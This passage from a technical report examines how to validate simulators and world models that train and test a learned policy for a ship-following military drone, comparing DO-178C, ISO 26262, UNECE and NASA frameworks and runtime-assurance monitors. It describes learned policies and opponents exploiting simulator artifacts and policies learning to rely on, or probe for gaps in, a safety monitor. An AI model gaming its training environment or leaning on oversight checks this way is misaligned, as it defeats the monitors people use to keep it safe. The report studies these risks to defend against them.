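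Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, studied how to correct this optimism. They altered successful robot demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object early, and ran the altered actions to see which failed. A model initially rated 80 percent of 484 confirmed failures as likely successes. After training on both the failures and the altered actions that still worked, four versions of the model rated 30 to 43 percent that way. On a real robot arm, the share of failures for which the generated result looked more like a success fell from 90 to 33 percent.

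The repair also raised the share of real successes wrongly rated as failures, from 31 to 38 percent for the version that reached 30 percent. On another group of tasks, the model rated only 2.5 percent of failures as successes, but 99 percent of successes as failures. A program should therefore measure both kinds of error. The ship-following program could not practically crash aircraft to collect examples of failure, but it could deliberately steer so that the camera loses sight of the ship.

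Long runs are harder still. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 324,000 generated segments, which were chained into complete robot tasks and paired with real runs. It found that following the robot's actions consistently over a long run mattered more than short-term visual realism. The ship-following mission lasts 20 minutes, far longer than most robot-arm tasks. But *RoboWorld* (2026) found that its world model failed mainly when the robot touched objects, which the aircraft doesn't do. Results from robot arms are therefore weak evidence about whether a world model would work for an aircraft. Evidence on driving policies is thinner, and Oefinger and colleagues did not compare policy scores with real results.

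A world model must also supply every input the policy uses. *ProWorld (2026)* points out that existing evaluators often leave out some camera views or the robot's joint positions. For the ship-following aircraft, the model would have to generate height, speed and heading that agree with the generated frames.

### Separate data and shared blind spots

Manual 5000.102 bans validating a simulator with data that helped to "create, fit, or train" it. For a learned component, this clearly excludes the training examples. It should also exclude live data that the developer used to choose between trained versions, since choosing the version that best matches a set of flights is a form of fitting. If the component approximates a physics code, a cautious tester would also exclude any flight data that engineers used to tune that code, because those data indirectly shaped the approximation.

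Large pretrained models make it difficult to confirm that validation data is separate from training data. *WorldEval*, for instance, started from a video model, WAN 2.1, and trained it further on 1,400 robot trajectories. A program office that does the same can list the data it added but may not know everything in the original training data. The simplest solution is to freeze the component before the validation flights, since data that didn't exist when training ended can't have influenced it.

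The manual's rule covers only the simulator's data. A developer could train the policy and the simulator's world model on the same recordings, validate the world model with new flights in similar conditions, and still comply. But the policy and the world model could then be unreliable in the same situations.

Suppose the recordings contain no ships that turn hard, although 10 percent of real missions include one. The policy succeeds in 20 percent of missions with a hard turn and 95 percent of the rest, so its true success rate is 87.5 percent. The world model, trained on the same recordings, only generates ships that hold a steady course or turn gently, so the success rate in simulation is 95 percent. More simulated flights won't reveal the policy's weakness, because the simulator never produces a hard turn.

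A better way to find a gap in the recordings, such as a lack of hard turns, is to list the conditions in the intended-use statement and count the recordings of each. Comparing the model with a conventional simulator would also help, because the simulator's equations allow a ship to turn hard whether or not anyone recorded it. Testing the model on withheld recordings won't reveal the gap, because they have it too. Comparing several world models may not reveal it either, since all of them may show the ship sailing straight on.

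Xu and colleagues also tested Cosmos Policy, a model that both chooses a robot's actions and predicts whether they will succeed. On one group of tasks, it completed 98 percent of attempts, but its predictions separated successful from failed action sequences no better than chance. The failures came from deliberately altered actions, so this doesn't prove that the model would miss its own mistakes. It does show that a model's success at a task is not evidence that it can predict which actions will succeed.

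The software that scores the simulated missions can be another source of shared error. A conventional simulator records where it placed the ship, but a world model may produce only video, so the scoring software has to determine whether the ship is in view. If it uses the aircraft's own detector, any false detection that misleads the policy will also be scored as a success. General-purpose AI models make scoring errors too. In examples from *RoboWorld*, GPT-4o gave success or near-success scores to videos in which the scene had barely changed. Zhang and colleagues used two AI models to judge outcomes and had a human expert settle every disagreement, which is a sensible minimum for runs that will be used as evidence.

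### Learned opponents and teammates

Manual 5000.102 gives simulated threats as an example of critical simulator use when real threats aren't available. This makes simulated opponents especially difficult to validate, because programs need them when they have little data about the real ones.

A developer can train a simulated opponent to imitate recorded behavior. Ordinary ship traffic is the obvious source for the ship-following program, but it only shows how ships move when no drone is following them. A warship's crew that notices a drone may turn, make smoke or shoot. Recordings of exercises are closer to a real encounter, but the crews are usually friendly forces acting as the enemy, so a model could reproduce the exercises perfectly and still be wrong about how a real enemy would behave.

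The other approach is to train the opponent by reinforcement learning to defeat the policy. This needs no recordings, but the opponent can exploit simulator artifacts just as the policy can. A simulated warship might learn to escape by reversing direction faster than a real ship could. The policy would then look worse than it is, and further training against that opponent would teach it to counter an impossible maneuver. Two sides that train together may also become good mainly at beating each other, so testers should include opponents the policy has never faced.

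Learned teammates are easier to validate because the program can usually fly with real teammates. Joint training is still risky because two simulated aircraft might learn to coordinate by rocking their wings slightly, a signal that a human pilot or a separately trained aircraft would neither make nor understand. Testers can check for this by replacing one of the aircraft with a teammate from outside the training.

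Even excellent intelligence about an enemy has a limited life, since a capable enemy will study the aircraft once it is in service and change tactics. It may therefore be better not to ask the simulator to predict what the enemy will do. The program could validate only the physical limits of the enemy ship, such as its top speed and turning rate, and then look for the most damaging behavior within them:

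worst-case score = minimum over o of J(π, o)

Here o is any opponent that respects the limits, and J(π, o) is the policy's score against it. Testers can estimate the worst case by freezing the policy and training new opponents against it. Suppose the policy succeeds in 90 percent of missions against ships that behave like recorded traffic and 55 percent against the best trained opponent. Its worst-case success rate in that simulator is at most 55 percent, and could be lower because the training may have missed a better tactic.

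A crewed vessel can try the same tactic in a live test. If the aircraft loses track of it, testers have found a real weakness, even if the simulated opponent was a poor model of the enemy.

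## Can aviation and automotive standards show how much trust a simulator needs?

Civil standards for aircraft and car software can show how closely a military program should check its simulator, because they grade software tools by the possible effects of their errors. They don't show whether a simulator represents the world accurately. Regulators have written separate frameworks for judging that, but these cover simulators used for evaluation and give little guidance on those used for training. None of these civil documents binds a military program unless the program adopts it.

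### How aviation grades software tools

DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA, is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. It gives each piece of software a level based on the worst result of a failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools developers use to write and check the software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the two as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to meet US airworthiness rules. An applicant who chooses them must follow them in every applicable respect.

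A developer has to qualify a tool if it automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output, explains Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software. DO-178C sorts such tools by three criteria. The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
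|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error, because its output becomes part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, when its results also justify dropping or reducing other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that generates flight code meets Criterion 1, and one that only checks whether code follows the project's coding rules meets Criterion 3. Criterion 2 covers a tool that checks one thing and lets the developer skip checking another. For example, a developer might use a tool to test a model of the software thoroughly and then do less testing of the code generated from it.

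*DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) explains that DO-178C relies on several verification "filters", so one can catch what another misses. A tool that lets a developer remove a filter therefore needs more scrutiny on Level A and B software. At TQL-4, the tool's requirements must describe everything it does, and someone must verify that the tool meets them. At TQL-1, testing is nearly as strict as it is for Level A flight software.

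### How the car industry does it

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, also starts from a tool's possible errors, but then looks at the rest of the development process. Siemens, which sells electronic design software, summarizes the two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if there is a good argument that the tool can neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 in every other case. Tool error detection is TD1 if the developer has high confidence of preventing or catching the tool's malfunctions, TD2 for medium confidence, and TD3 for anything less. Together they give a tool confidence level (TCL):

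| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need formal qualification, but tools at TCL1 do not, according to *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, a guide from the consultancy Validas. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) says that a team determines a tool's impact separately for each use case. This resembles the defense rule that each accreditation covers one specific intended use.

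### Classifying the ship-following simulator

The aircraft's software level depends on the harm a failure could cause. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes software that recognizes airport signs and is meant to meet Level C. The same software could need Level B or A if its output fed a system that steers the aircraft automatically. The ship detector does feed such a system, but nobody is on board and the aircraft would usually crash into open water. Level C is therefore a reasonable assumption, though Level B might be right for flights close to crewed ships.

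| How the program uses the simulator | DO-178C, Level C | DO-178C, Level B | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with no independent check of the policy | TQL-3 | TQL-2 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 |
| Training, with full independent verification of the policy | None | None | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 |
| Evaluation, with live flights likely to expose a wrong result | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TI2 and TD2, so TCL2 |
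| Evaluation, with results that justify dropping other checks | TQL-5 | TQL-4 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 |

DO-178C is most demanding when a simulator's output is used for training without being checked, because the simulator's errors can enter the policy's parameters and therefore the flight software. A simulator used for evaluation can only miss errors that already exist. The emphasis in defense accreditation is nearly the opposite, because Manual 5000.102 concentrates on runs for record rather than training.

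This classification doesn't quite fit DO-178C, because the simulator outputs camera frames and rewards, and a separate training program turns them into parameters. It makes sense to treat the two as one tool, since an error in either can change the policy, but the criteria don't mention training. *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending the criteria to tools that manage machine-learning data and train models.

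ISO 26262 doesn't rank training above evaluation. It gives the same impact rating to a tool that introduces errors and a tool that misses them, so everything depends on whether another step would catch the mistake. For this program, that is probably the better approach. Let p be the chance that training produces a policy with a serious flaw, and d the chance that later tests catch it. Then

chance of fielding a flawed policy = p × (1 − d)

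With p at 30 percent and d at 60 percent, the result is 12 percent. A training simulator that halved p would cut this to 6 percent, and so would an evaluation simulator that halved the chance of a miss. DO-178C can set looser requirements for a checking tool because the tool is normally one of several checks. For rare conditions at sea, the evaluation simulator may be almost the only check the program has, so TQL-5 looks too low for it.

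### What independent verification changes

As the second row of the table shows, neither standard requires qualification of the training simulator if someone fully verifies the trained policy. Full verification is realistic for generated code, because an engineer can review each line against a requirement, but a neural network has no such lines to review.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) treats the trained model as a set of detailed software requirements and argues that tests on suitable datasets can then meet most of the verification objectives for those requirements. But testing does not resolve traceability (connecting each requirement to the part of the software that fulfills it) or coverage (showing that the tests exercised all of the software). A program would therefore have trouble defending a claim today that it had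 fully verified its flight policy.

Verifying a result can be much easier than producing it. In a study for NASA, Wagner and Cofer examined tools that try to prove that software has a certain property. Because these tools are complicated and hard to qualify, the study investigated having the tool write out its proof so that a separate program could check it. The developer could then qualify only the checker. But a learned policy doesn't come with a proof that it works at sea, so it can only be checked with live flights and other simulators.

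The value of these checks depends on their independence. In the earlier example of a flaw that appears in 2 percent of missions, the 30 live flights had a 45 percent chance of revealing it. The program would need 114 flights for a 90 percent chance. More runs in the training simulator won't help find the flaw if an error in that simulator caused it.

Suppose the program adds a separate evaluation simulator with an 80 percent chance of reproducing the flaw, and testers recognize the flaw whenever they see it. The total chance of detection rises to

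1 − 0.55 × 0.2 = 89 percent.

If the second simulator takes its camera model from the same source, it has only a 20 percent chance of reproducing the flaw, and the total is 56 percent. ISO 26262 sets no numerical boundaries between high, medium and low confidence, but 56 percent could hardly count as high. On these figures, a program with a dependent second simulator should classify its training simulator as TCL3, while one with an independent second simulator might argue for TCL2.

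### Where the comparison with tools fails

Tool qualification checks a tool against its own requirements. This works for a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, because the programming language's definition determines the correct output. A simulator has no equivalent definition of how the sea looks to an infrared camera from 3 meters up. If its requirements omit glare at low altitude, the simulator can meet all of them without modeling that glare.

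DO-330 does include a form of validation. According to Pothon, the user must review the tool's operational requirements for completeness and relevance, and must run the tool to confirm that it meets the needs of the software project. The ship-following program could write an operational requirement that simulated and live success rates agree to within 5 percentage points, and DO-330 would then require evidence of that agreement. But it wouldn't help the program decide how many flights to make, where to fly them, or how to allow for uncertainty, so the team would still have to do an ordinary validation study.

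Learning also undermines two common ways to qualify a tool. The first is to rely on its record of past use, which *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* lists among the ISO 26262 options. If a simulator had predicted the behavior of hand-written autopilots well for ten years, that would be weak evidence about its accuracy for a newly trained policy, which may fly in conditions those autopilots never reached. The second is to run the tool on a limited set of test cases. The same paper qualifies its own verification tool this way and considers a subset sufficient because the aim is to show that the tool is accurate, not to cover every case. With a training simulator, the policy may end up in the very cases that were not tested.

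The word "simulation" can cause confusion here too, because in DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, it means running a model of the software's own design. DO-331 lets developers use this kind of simulation in place of some reviews, and the FAA asks them to justify in detail how it satisfies each review objective. The results provide no evidence about waves, cameras or other ships.

### Frameworks written for simulators

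The most developed civil framework comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle rules. Its guidelines for testing automated driving include a credibility assessment for simulators, based on five properties. The right-hand column applies these properties to the ship-following simulator when it is used for evaluation.

| Property | What the ship-following program would have to show |
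|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulator can represent, such as glare or a ship that turns hard, and the risks of relying on it |
| Accuracy | How closely it reproduces data from live flights |
| Correctness | That its data and algorithms are sound |
| Usability | That the people who run it have the necessary training and experience |
| Fitness for purpose | That it suits this assessment at night in waves of up to two meters |

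The manufacturer supports these with evidence about how it manages the simulator, the team's expertise, data sources, verification, validation and uncertainty. UNECE borrowed from ISO 26262 to decide how much evidence to ask for. A simulator needs closer assessment when its results influence the safety decision more and when a wrong decision could do more harm. UNECE's approach keeps the useful part of tool qualification, the grading by consequences, and adds the comparison with reality that tool qualification lacks.

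The European Union put this assessment into law in August 2022 with Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer that uses a simulator to validate such a vehicle must show that the simulator is credible. The regulation applies directly in every member state.

UNECE's forum adopted a broader regulation on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering vehicles including cars, buses and trucks. Manufacturers must ensure that virtual testing tools meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes a draft explanatory document that covers simulation credibility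 and gives examples of how to interpret the requirements.

The new regulation is probably not yet in force. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reported that it would take effect in about a month, but the treaty behind these regulations normally gives governments six months from notification to object, which suggests it will take effect in early 2027. The United States is not a party to that treaty but belongs to a parallel agreement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a technical regulation proposed under that agreement, which would require virtual, track and real-world testing together. Neither regulation would apply to a military aircraft.

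NASA-STD-7009B, the 2024 version of NASA's standard for models and simulations, comes closer to the defense process. NASA began the series after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. During that flight, engineers had assessed the damage from a piece of foam with a model that they had only checked against pieces hundreds of times smaller. The credibility scale in this series of standards has eight factors:

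- Development: the origin of the data behind the simulator, verification and validation.
- Use: the origin of the inputs for the particular analysis, the uncertainty of the results, and their robustness, meaning how much they change when the inputs change.
- Supporting evidence: the simulator's history and how well the team manages it.

Each factor gets a score from 0 to 4, and the highest score for validation requires agreement with data from the real system in its real environment. The program decides which scores are good enough. For the ship-following aircraft, separate scores would be more informative than a single grade, since the simulator might have excellent verification but almost no validation below 5 meters. The standard binds NASA's contractors only where a contract or program document cites it, and the Department of Defense does not have to use it.

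Aviation is also starting to treat simulators separately from software tools. *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL*, from EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, sets out how a manufacturer can use simulation as evidence of how a vertical take-off aircraft handles.

All of these frameworks are used to judge whether a simulator's results are good evidence about a vehicle or a mission. None of the UNECE properties or NASA factors covers whether the vehicle's software learned in the same simulator. A program that borrows one of these frameworks should add that question, along with the list of known artifacts and the states the policy visits. It would still need its own criteria for using the simulator in training.

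### Machine-learning standards in 2025 and 2026

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing aviation's standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment from August until mid-September 2025, according to *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, and *GURU* (2026), a paper from November, both list the standard as still under development. A program in December 2026 therefore has no final text to follow on simulation or synthetic data.

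The standard's general approach is public. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes a W-shaped development process made up of two Vs. The first V covers the design and validation of the model, and the second covers its implementation and verification on the hardware that will run it. The standard draws heavily on DO-178C, and European regulators will probably accept it as a way to meet their future rules on AI. A simulator could matter in both Vs. For instance, it could supply the data for designing the ship detector and later feed test frames to the finished aircraft computer.

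Like DOT&E, European regulators have been slow to deal with reinforcement learning. The EU's first proposed rules on AI in aviation cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In 2026, the EU's aviation safety agency released a third version of its technical guidance, which does address reinforcement learning, and took comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). The new version also explores operations in which the human user is remote or absent, which would describe the ship-following aircraft well. It was still a proposal in September, when the agency summarized its work for Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026).

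The car industry has ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary document published in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues faster than a full standard and reviews later. It covers training and test datasets and has a chapter on confidence in the tools used to develop AI models. A simulator that renders training frames would seem to come under both, as a source of data and as a tool. The developer still has to justify how similar the synthetic data must be to real data. More specific guidance may follow, since *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists an international technical report on synthetic data as under development.

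In the meantime, a program can narrow a system's operating conditions to those its simulator can reproduce. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) describes a team that did this for an aircraft vision system. Labeling enough real images to train and test the system would have cost too much, so the team generated synthetic ones with Google Earth Studio. That tool couldn't produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. The team decided that these limits weren't critical and narrowed the system's official operating conditions to match them. It later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary the weather and lighting.

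The team also concluded that accepting synthetic images requires a stated rationale and a verification activity. The ship-following program could provide both for its detector, but it couldn't narrow the conditions as easily because its intended use is to follow ships at night. A renderer without realistic night scenes would be unsuitable, however well the developer had qualified it as a tool.

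## Does runtime assurance reduce the trust a training simulator needs?

Runtime assurance can reduce the trust that a training simulator needs for safety, but not for mission performance. An unproven policy flies the aircraft, and a monitor hands control to simpler, trusted software when the policy is about to break a safety limit, such as a minimum height. An error the policy learned in the simulator is then less likely to crash the aircraft into the sea, although it can still make the aircraft lose track of the ship. The program must now also trust the model that the monitor uses to decide when to intervene.

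### How the override works

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe an arrangement with these parts:

- The untrusted controller, here the learned policy, proposes an action.
- A monitor predicts where that action would lead.
- A decision rule either passes the action on or replaces it.
- A trusted backup, such as a short program that levels the wings and pulls up, supplies the replacement.

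The monitor checks whether the aircraft is in a safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits from then on. This set is smaller than the set of all states within the limits. Checking the minimum height alone isn't enough, because an aircraft 3 meters above that height and diving at 40 meters per second can't be stopped from going below it.

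A switching design, often called Simplex, uses the policy's action if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and the backup's action otherwise. Engineers can derive a formula for the safe set in advance. If that is too hard, the monitor can simulate the backup maneuver during flight and check that it stays within the limits, so the aircraft carries a small simulator.

Since 2014, F-16s have used a switching system to avoid hitting the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The method is the same when the untrusted controller is a learned policy instead of a person.

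The other main design is a filter, which changes the policy's action as little as possible. Let h(s) be a safety margin that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. At each step, the filter looks for the action u that makes

(u − policy's action)²

as small as possible while meeting the control barrier condition:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2 and the margin is 10 meters, the margin must be at least 8 meters after one step and 6.4 after two. The margin can shrink toward zero but never become negative if it starts at zero or above, some available action always meets the condition, and the filter predicts the next state correctly. A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

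### The argument for trusting the simulator less

The case for a less credible training simulator depends on four premises:

1. The protected limits rule out every outcome that would count as a safety failure.
2. The monitor has accurate state estimates and a correct model of the aircraft, and it acts in time.
3. The backup keeps the aircraft within the limits from every state in which it takes over.
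4. The monitor and backup work equally well whatever the policy learned.

If all four are true, errors from training can't cause a safety failure, so the training simulator needs less credibility for safety. The logic is sound, and Hobbs and colleagues make a similar claim for any mechanism whose output is always verifiably safe. But they also warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that model.

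### An altitude floor

Suppose the ship-following aircraft has a floor 10 meters above the water, and the policy puts it into a dive at 40 meters per second. If v is the speed of descent, a the upward deceleration of the backup maneuver and t the delay before it takes effect, the aircraft needs a height of

v²/(2a) + v × t

to stop descending. The monitor's model has a deceleration of 20 m/s² and no delay, so it expects the aircraft to need 1,600/40 = 40 meters. It starts the pull-up 40 meters above the floor, at a height of 50 meters.

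| What is really true | Height needed to stop | Lowest point above the water |
|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | 40.0 m | 10.0 m |
| The deceleration is 18 m/s² | 44.4 m | 5.6 m |
| There is also a delay of 0.1 seconds | 48.4 m | 1.6 m |
| The policy also accelerates downward at 10 m/s² during the delay | 50.7 m | The aircraft hits the water |

These errors are all small. A 10 percent error in deceleration would be ordinary in a training simulator, but here it uses up almost half the distance between the floor and the sea. A small percentage error in measured speed causes about twice that percentage error in stopping distance, which depends on the square of the speed. An altimeter that reads 3 meters too high reduces the actual height above the sea by another 3 meters.

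A filter has the same weakness. If it overpredicts the margin by up to ε at every step, the margin can settle as low as −ε/α. With α at 0.2, an error of 20 centimeters per step could let the aircraft fly a meter below the safe boundary.

Giving the monitor pessimistic figures fixes this problem. A monitor that assumed all the errors in the table would start the pull-up 50.7 meters above the floor. These assumptions restrict the policy little in normal flight, since in a gentle descent at 5 meters per second they add only about 1 meter to the stopping distance.

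Testers can also measure the backup's deceleration and delay without the policy. A pilot or a conventional autopilot can fly the dives, with the floor set at a safe height such as 500 meters, and the results remain valid when the developer retrains the policy. This is an advantage over validating a simulator for the policy itself. But the policy still determines the state the aircraft is in when the backup takes over. If the aircraft is steeply banked then, rolling level might take half a second, which at 40 meters per second uses another 20 meters. The test dives therefore have to include steep banks and other unusual attitudes, including ones a pilot would normally avoid.

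### Evidence on models and state estimates

The most relevant flight test used the X-62A, which also flew DARPA's AI agents. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. Their design blends the two commands instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − w) × pilot's command + w × backup's command

The weight w is close to 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set. When a human pilot, rather than an AI, deliberately tried to break the limits, the system kept the aircraft between the altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of a restricted area.

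The measured load on the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The system's commands stayed within the limit, but its model represented the aircraft's response as a simple lag, and the real response was more complicated. Singletary and colleagues accept that their safety assurances are "predicated on the choice of model". They could remove the overshoots by adding a margin or modelling the response better.

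The flights are good evidence that a simplified model can protect an altitude limit on a fast aircraft, at least when the floor is thousands of feet up. They are weaker evidence about learned policies. A pilot made a limited number of attempts to break the limits, while a policy trained with the monitor would have millions of episodes to find a gap in it. The aircraft also bounced slightly when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because control kept switching between the pilot and the backup. A policy that had never experienced this in training might respond badly.

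An experiment with poor state estimates had a less encouraging result. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones in shared airspace. A learned policy adjusted each drone's speed to keep it at least 100 meters from the others, using satellite navigation data that an adversary had corrupted. Zongo and Wei estimated the most dangerous positions and speeds consistent with the corrupted data, and used this estimate in two ways.

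A filter with a control barrier condition had no measurable effect on how often drones came within 100 meters of each other. The second method gave the policy the worst-case estimate as its observation and did not change its actions. This cut such encounters from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, averaged over the levels of corruption. With accurate navigation data, however, it raised them from 0.02 to 0.08, probably because the policy was reacting to dangers that weren't there.

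Zongo and Wei attribute the filter's failure to its one-second lookahead, which disrupted the longer sequences of speed changes that the policy had learned. They still say the filter provides a guarantee that could support certification. That guarantee is limited, because the drones came too close even though some available action almost always met the barrier condition. For example, the filter's prediction assumed that the other drone would hold its speed, but every drone was adjusting its own. A program should therefore test whether a filter prevents the actual failure, as well as prove that it satisfies its own condition.

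### What the limits leave out

A minimum height does not help the aircraft find a ship. Suppose the policy learned to skim the waves because the training simulator omits glare below 5 meters, and the program adds the 10-meter floor only to the real aircraft. Each time the policy descends too far, the backup pulls the aircraft up, and the camera may point at the sky for much of the flight. The aircraft then fails its mission even though it stays within its limits.

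Even some safety failures are hard for a monitor to catch. If the aircraft were armed and its detector mistook a fishing boat for a frigate, a monitor could prevent the attack only with a more trustworthy way to recognize ships. A geographic boundary would help in some cases, but it can't distinguish between two ships in the same area. Runtime assurance works best for limits on quantities the aircraft can measure reliably, such as height, speed and position.

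A runtime assurance system can also protect one quantity while leaving another unprotected. The X-62A system did not control airspeed, and Singletary and colleagues write that speed dropped rapidly in some tests. They suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

### When the policy comes to depend on the backup

Developers often run the monitor during training as well. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to test the effects of this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study removes or changes one part of a system at a time to see what it contributes. This one compared two learning algorithms, four types of runtime assurance and several ways of using it in training, with 10 random starting points for each combination. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a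 spacecraft in two or three dimensions, all in simulation.

In the docking tasks, the monitor enforced a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft approached its target. After training, the researchers tested each agent with the monitor on and off. A large drop in performance without it meant that the agent had come to depend on it. These are the success rates for an algorithm called PPO, with a switching monitor that simulated its backup maneuver:

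| Task | Penalty for interventions during training? | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents did not become dependent on the monitor in the pendulum task under these two training methods, and in the docking tasks dependence varied with the random starting point. Dependence was less likely when training subtracted a small penalty for each intervention, and when the monitor used a formula for the safe set. With both the penalty and the formula, agents in the 2D task succeeded 88 percent of the time with the monitor and 89 percent without it.

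But a stable success rate can hide unsafe behavior. Agents trained with the formula-based monitor and no penalty for breaking the limits still docked 83 percent of the time after the researchers switched the monitor off, but they averaged 155 violations in episodes of about 230 steps. Agents trained with neither averaged 132, so the violations were probably due more to the missing penalty than to the monitor. Across the study, Hamilton and colleagues found that training with the penalty but no monitor was consistently among the best methods.

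*Learning When to Act* (2026), a more recent experiment, found a larger benefit from training with a monitor. When the experiment removed both the override and its penalty, controllers for a cart-pole and a quadrotor controlled their systems much less tightly. One measure of the quadrotor's deviation rose from 2.33 to 6.99. Because the experiment removed the two together, it doesn't show which of them mattered.

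Dependence might seem harmless if the monitor is always on in service. But no real backup works every time, so the risk also depends on how often the policy needs it:

expected failures per flight = interventions per flight × chance that an intervention fails

Suppose the backup fails once in 10,000 interventions. A policy that needs it once in 100 flights would cause one failure in a million flights. A policy that has learned to dive at the ship and let the backup pull it out, 20 times per flight, would cause one failure in 500 flights, even though the monitor and backup work equally well in both cases. The third premise, that the backup always keeps the aircraft within the limits, is false here, so training errors can still affect safety by increasing the number of interventions.

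### The civil standard and the Pentagon's guidebook

The main civil standard for this approach is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organization ASTM. ASTM wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft with software too complex to certify in the usual way. The standard adds an input manager to the monitor, switch and backup. The input manager checks incoming data so that the trusted parts don't act on bad readings, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees. The developer must build all the trusted parts to the level of rigor that a safety assessment requires, but the learned policy doesn't have to meet that level.

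F3269 also requires the designer to work out the system's coverage:

coverage = (states where some monitor works) ∩ (states where some backup works)

The symbol ∩ means that a state must belong to both groups. Suppose the ship-following aircraft's monitor works at any height below 500 meters, but the pull-up needs an airspeed of at least 18 meters per second. If the policy slows the aircraft to 16 meters per second for a longer look at the ship, the aircraft is outside the coverage, whatever its height. ASTM allows the system to operate only within its coverage, so the program would have to add a protected minimum speed. If the program instead relied on simulation to show that the policy never flies that slowly, it would again have to trust a simulator of the policy's behavior.

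Two other provisions of F3269 address problems in the altitude example and the docking study. The designer must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and should not use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed policy. Like the other civil standards, F3269 binds a military program only if the program adopts it.

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends runtime assurance as a test method. It says that a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy software, with the authority to bring the system to a fail-safe condition, permits more aggressive exploratory testing. For the ship-following program, that could mean live flights near the edge of the operational envelope, where validation data are scarce. Testers would need to record every intervention, because the system's behavior while the wrapper has control is not evidence about the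 policy.

The guidebook also lists disadvantages. Defining a safety boundary in many dimensions and checking it in real time is "a significant challenge", the monitoring uses computing power, and the wrapper itself needs verification and validation. Its section on runtime assurance doesn't suggest that a program can accept a less credible training simulator in return.

### Which criteria can a program relax?

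A program could still make that case itself, since the department's general instruction on simulators ties the effort to the risk of relying on them. A verified override reduces one part of the risk, and a similar argument could support a lighter tool classification under the civil standards. The accreditation criteria for the ship-following program might change as follows:

| Criterion | Can the program relax it? | Reason |
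|---|---|---|
| The training simulator is accurate outside the protected limits | Yes, if the same limits apply during training | The policy can't gain by going there |
| The training simulator predicts exactly when a dive becomes unrecoverable | Yes, within the coverage | The monitor makes this judgment in flight |
| The training simulator has no exploitable artifacts within the limits | No | They can still ruin the mission or cause more interventions |
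| The training simulator reproduces the monitor and backup, including delays | No, this becomes a new requirement | The policy may learn to rely on them |
| The monitor's model of the aircraft agrees with live recoveries | No, this needs stricter evidence | Small errors can break the limit |
| The evaluation simulator predicts the success rate | No | The override doesn't protect mission performance |

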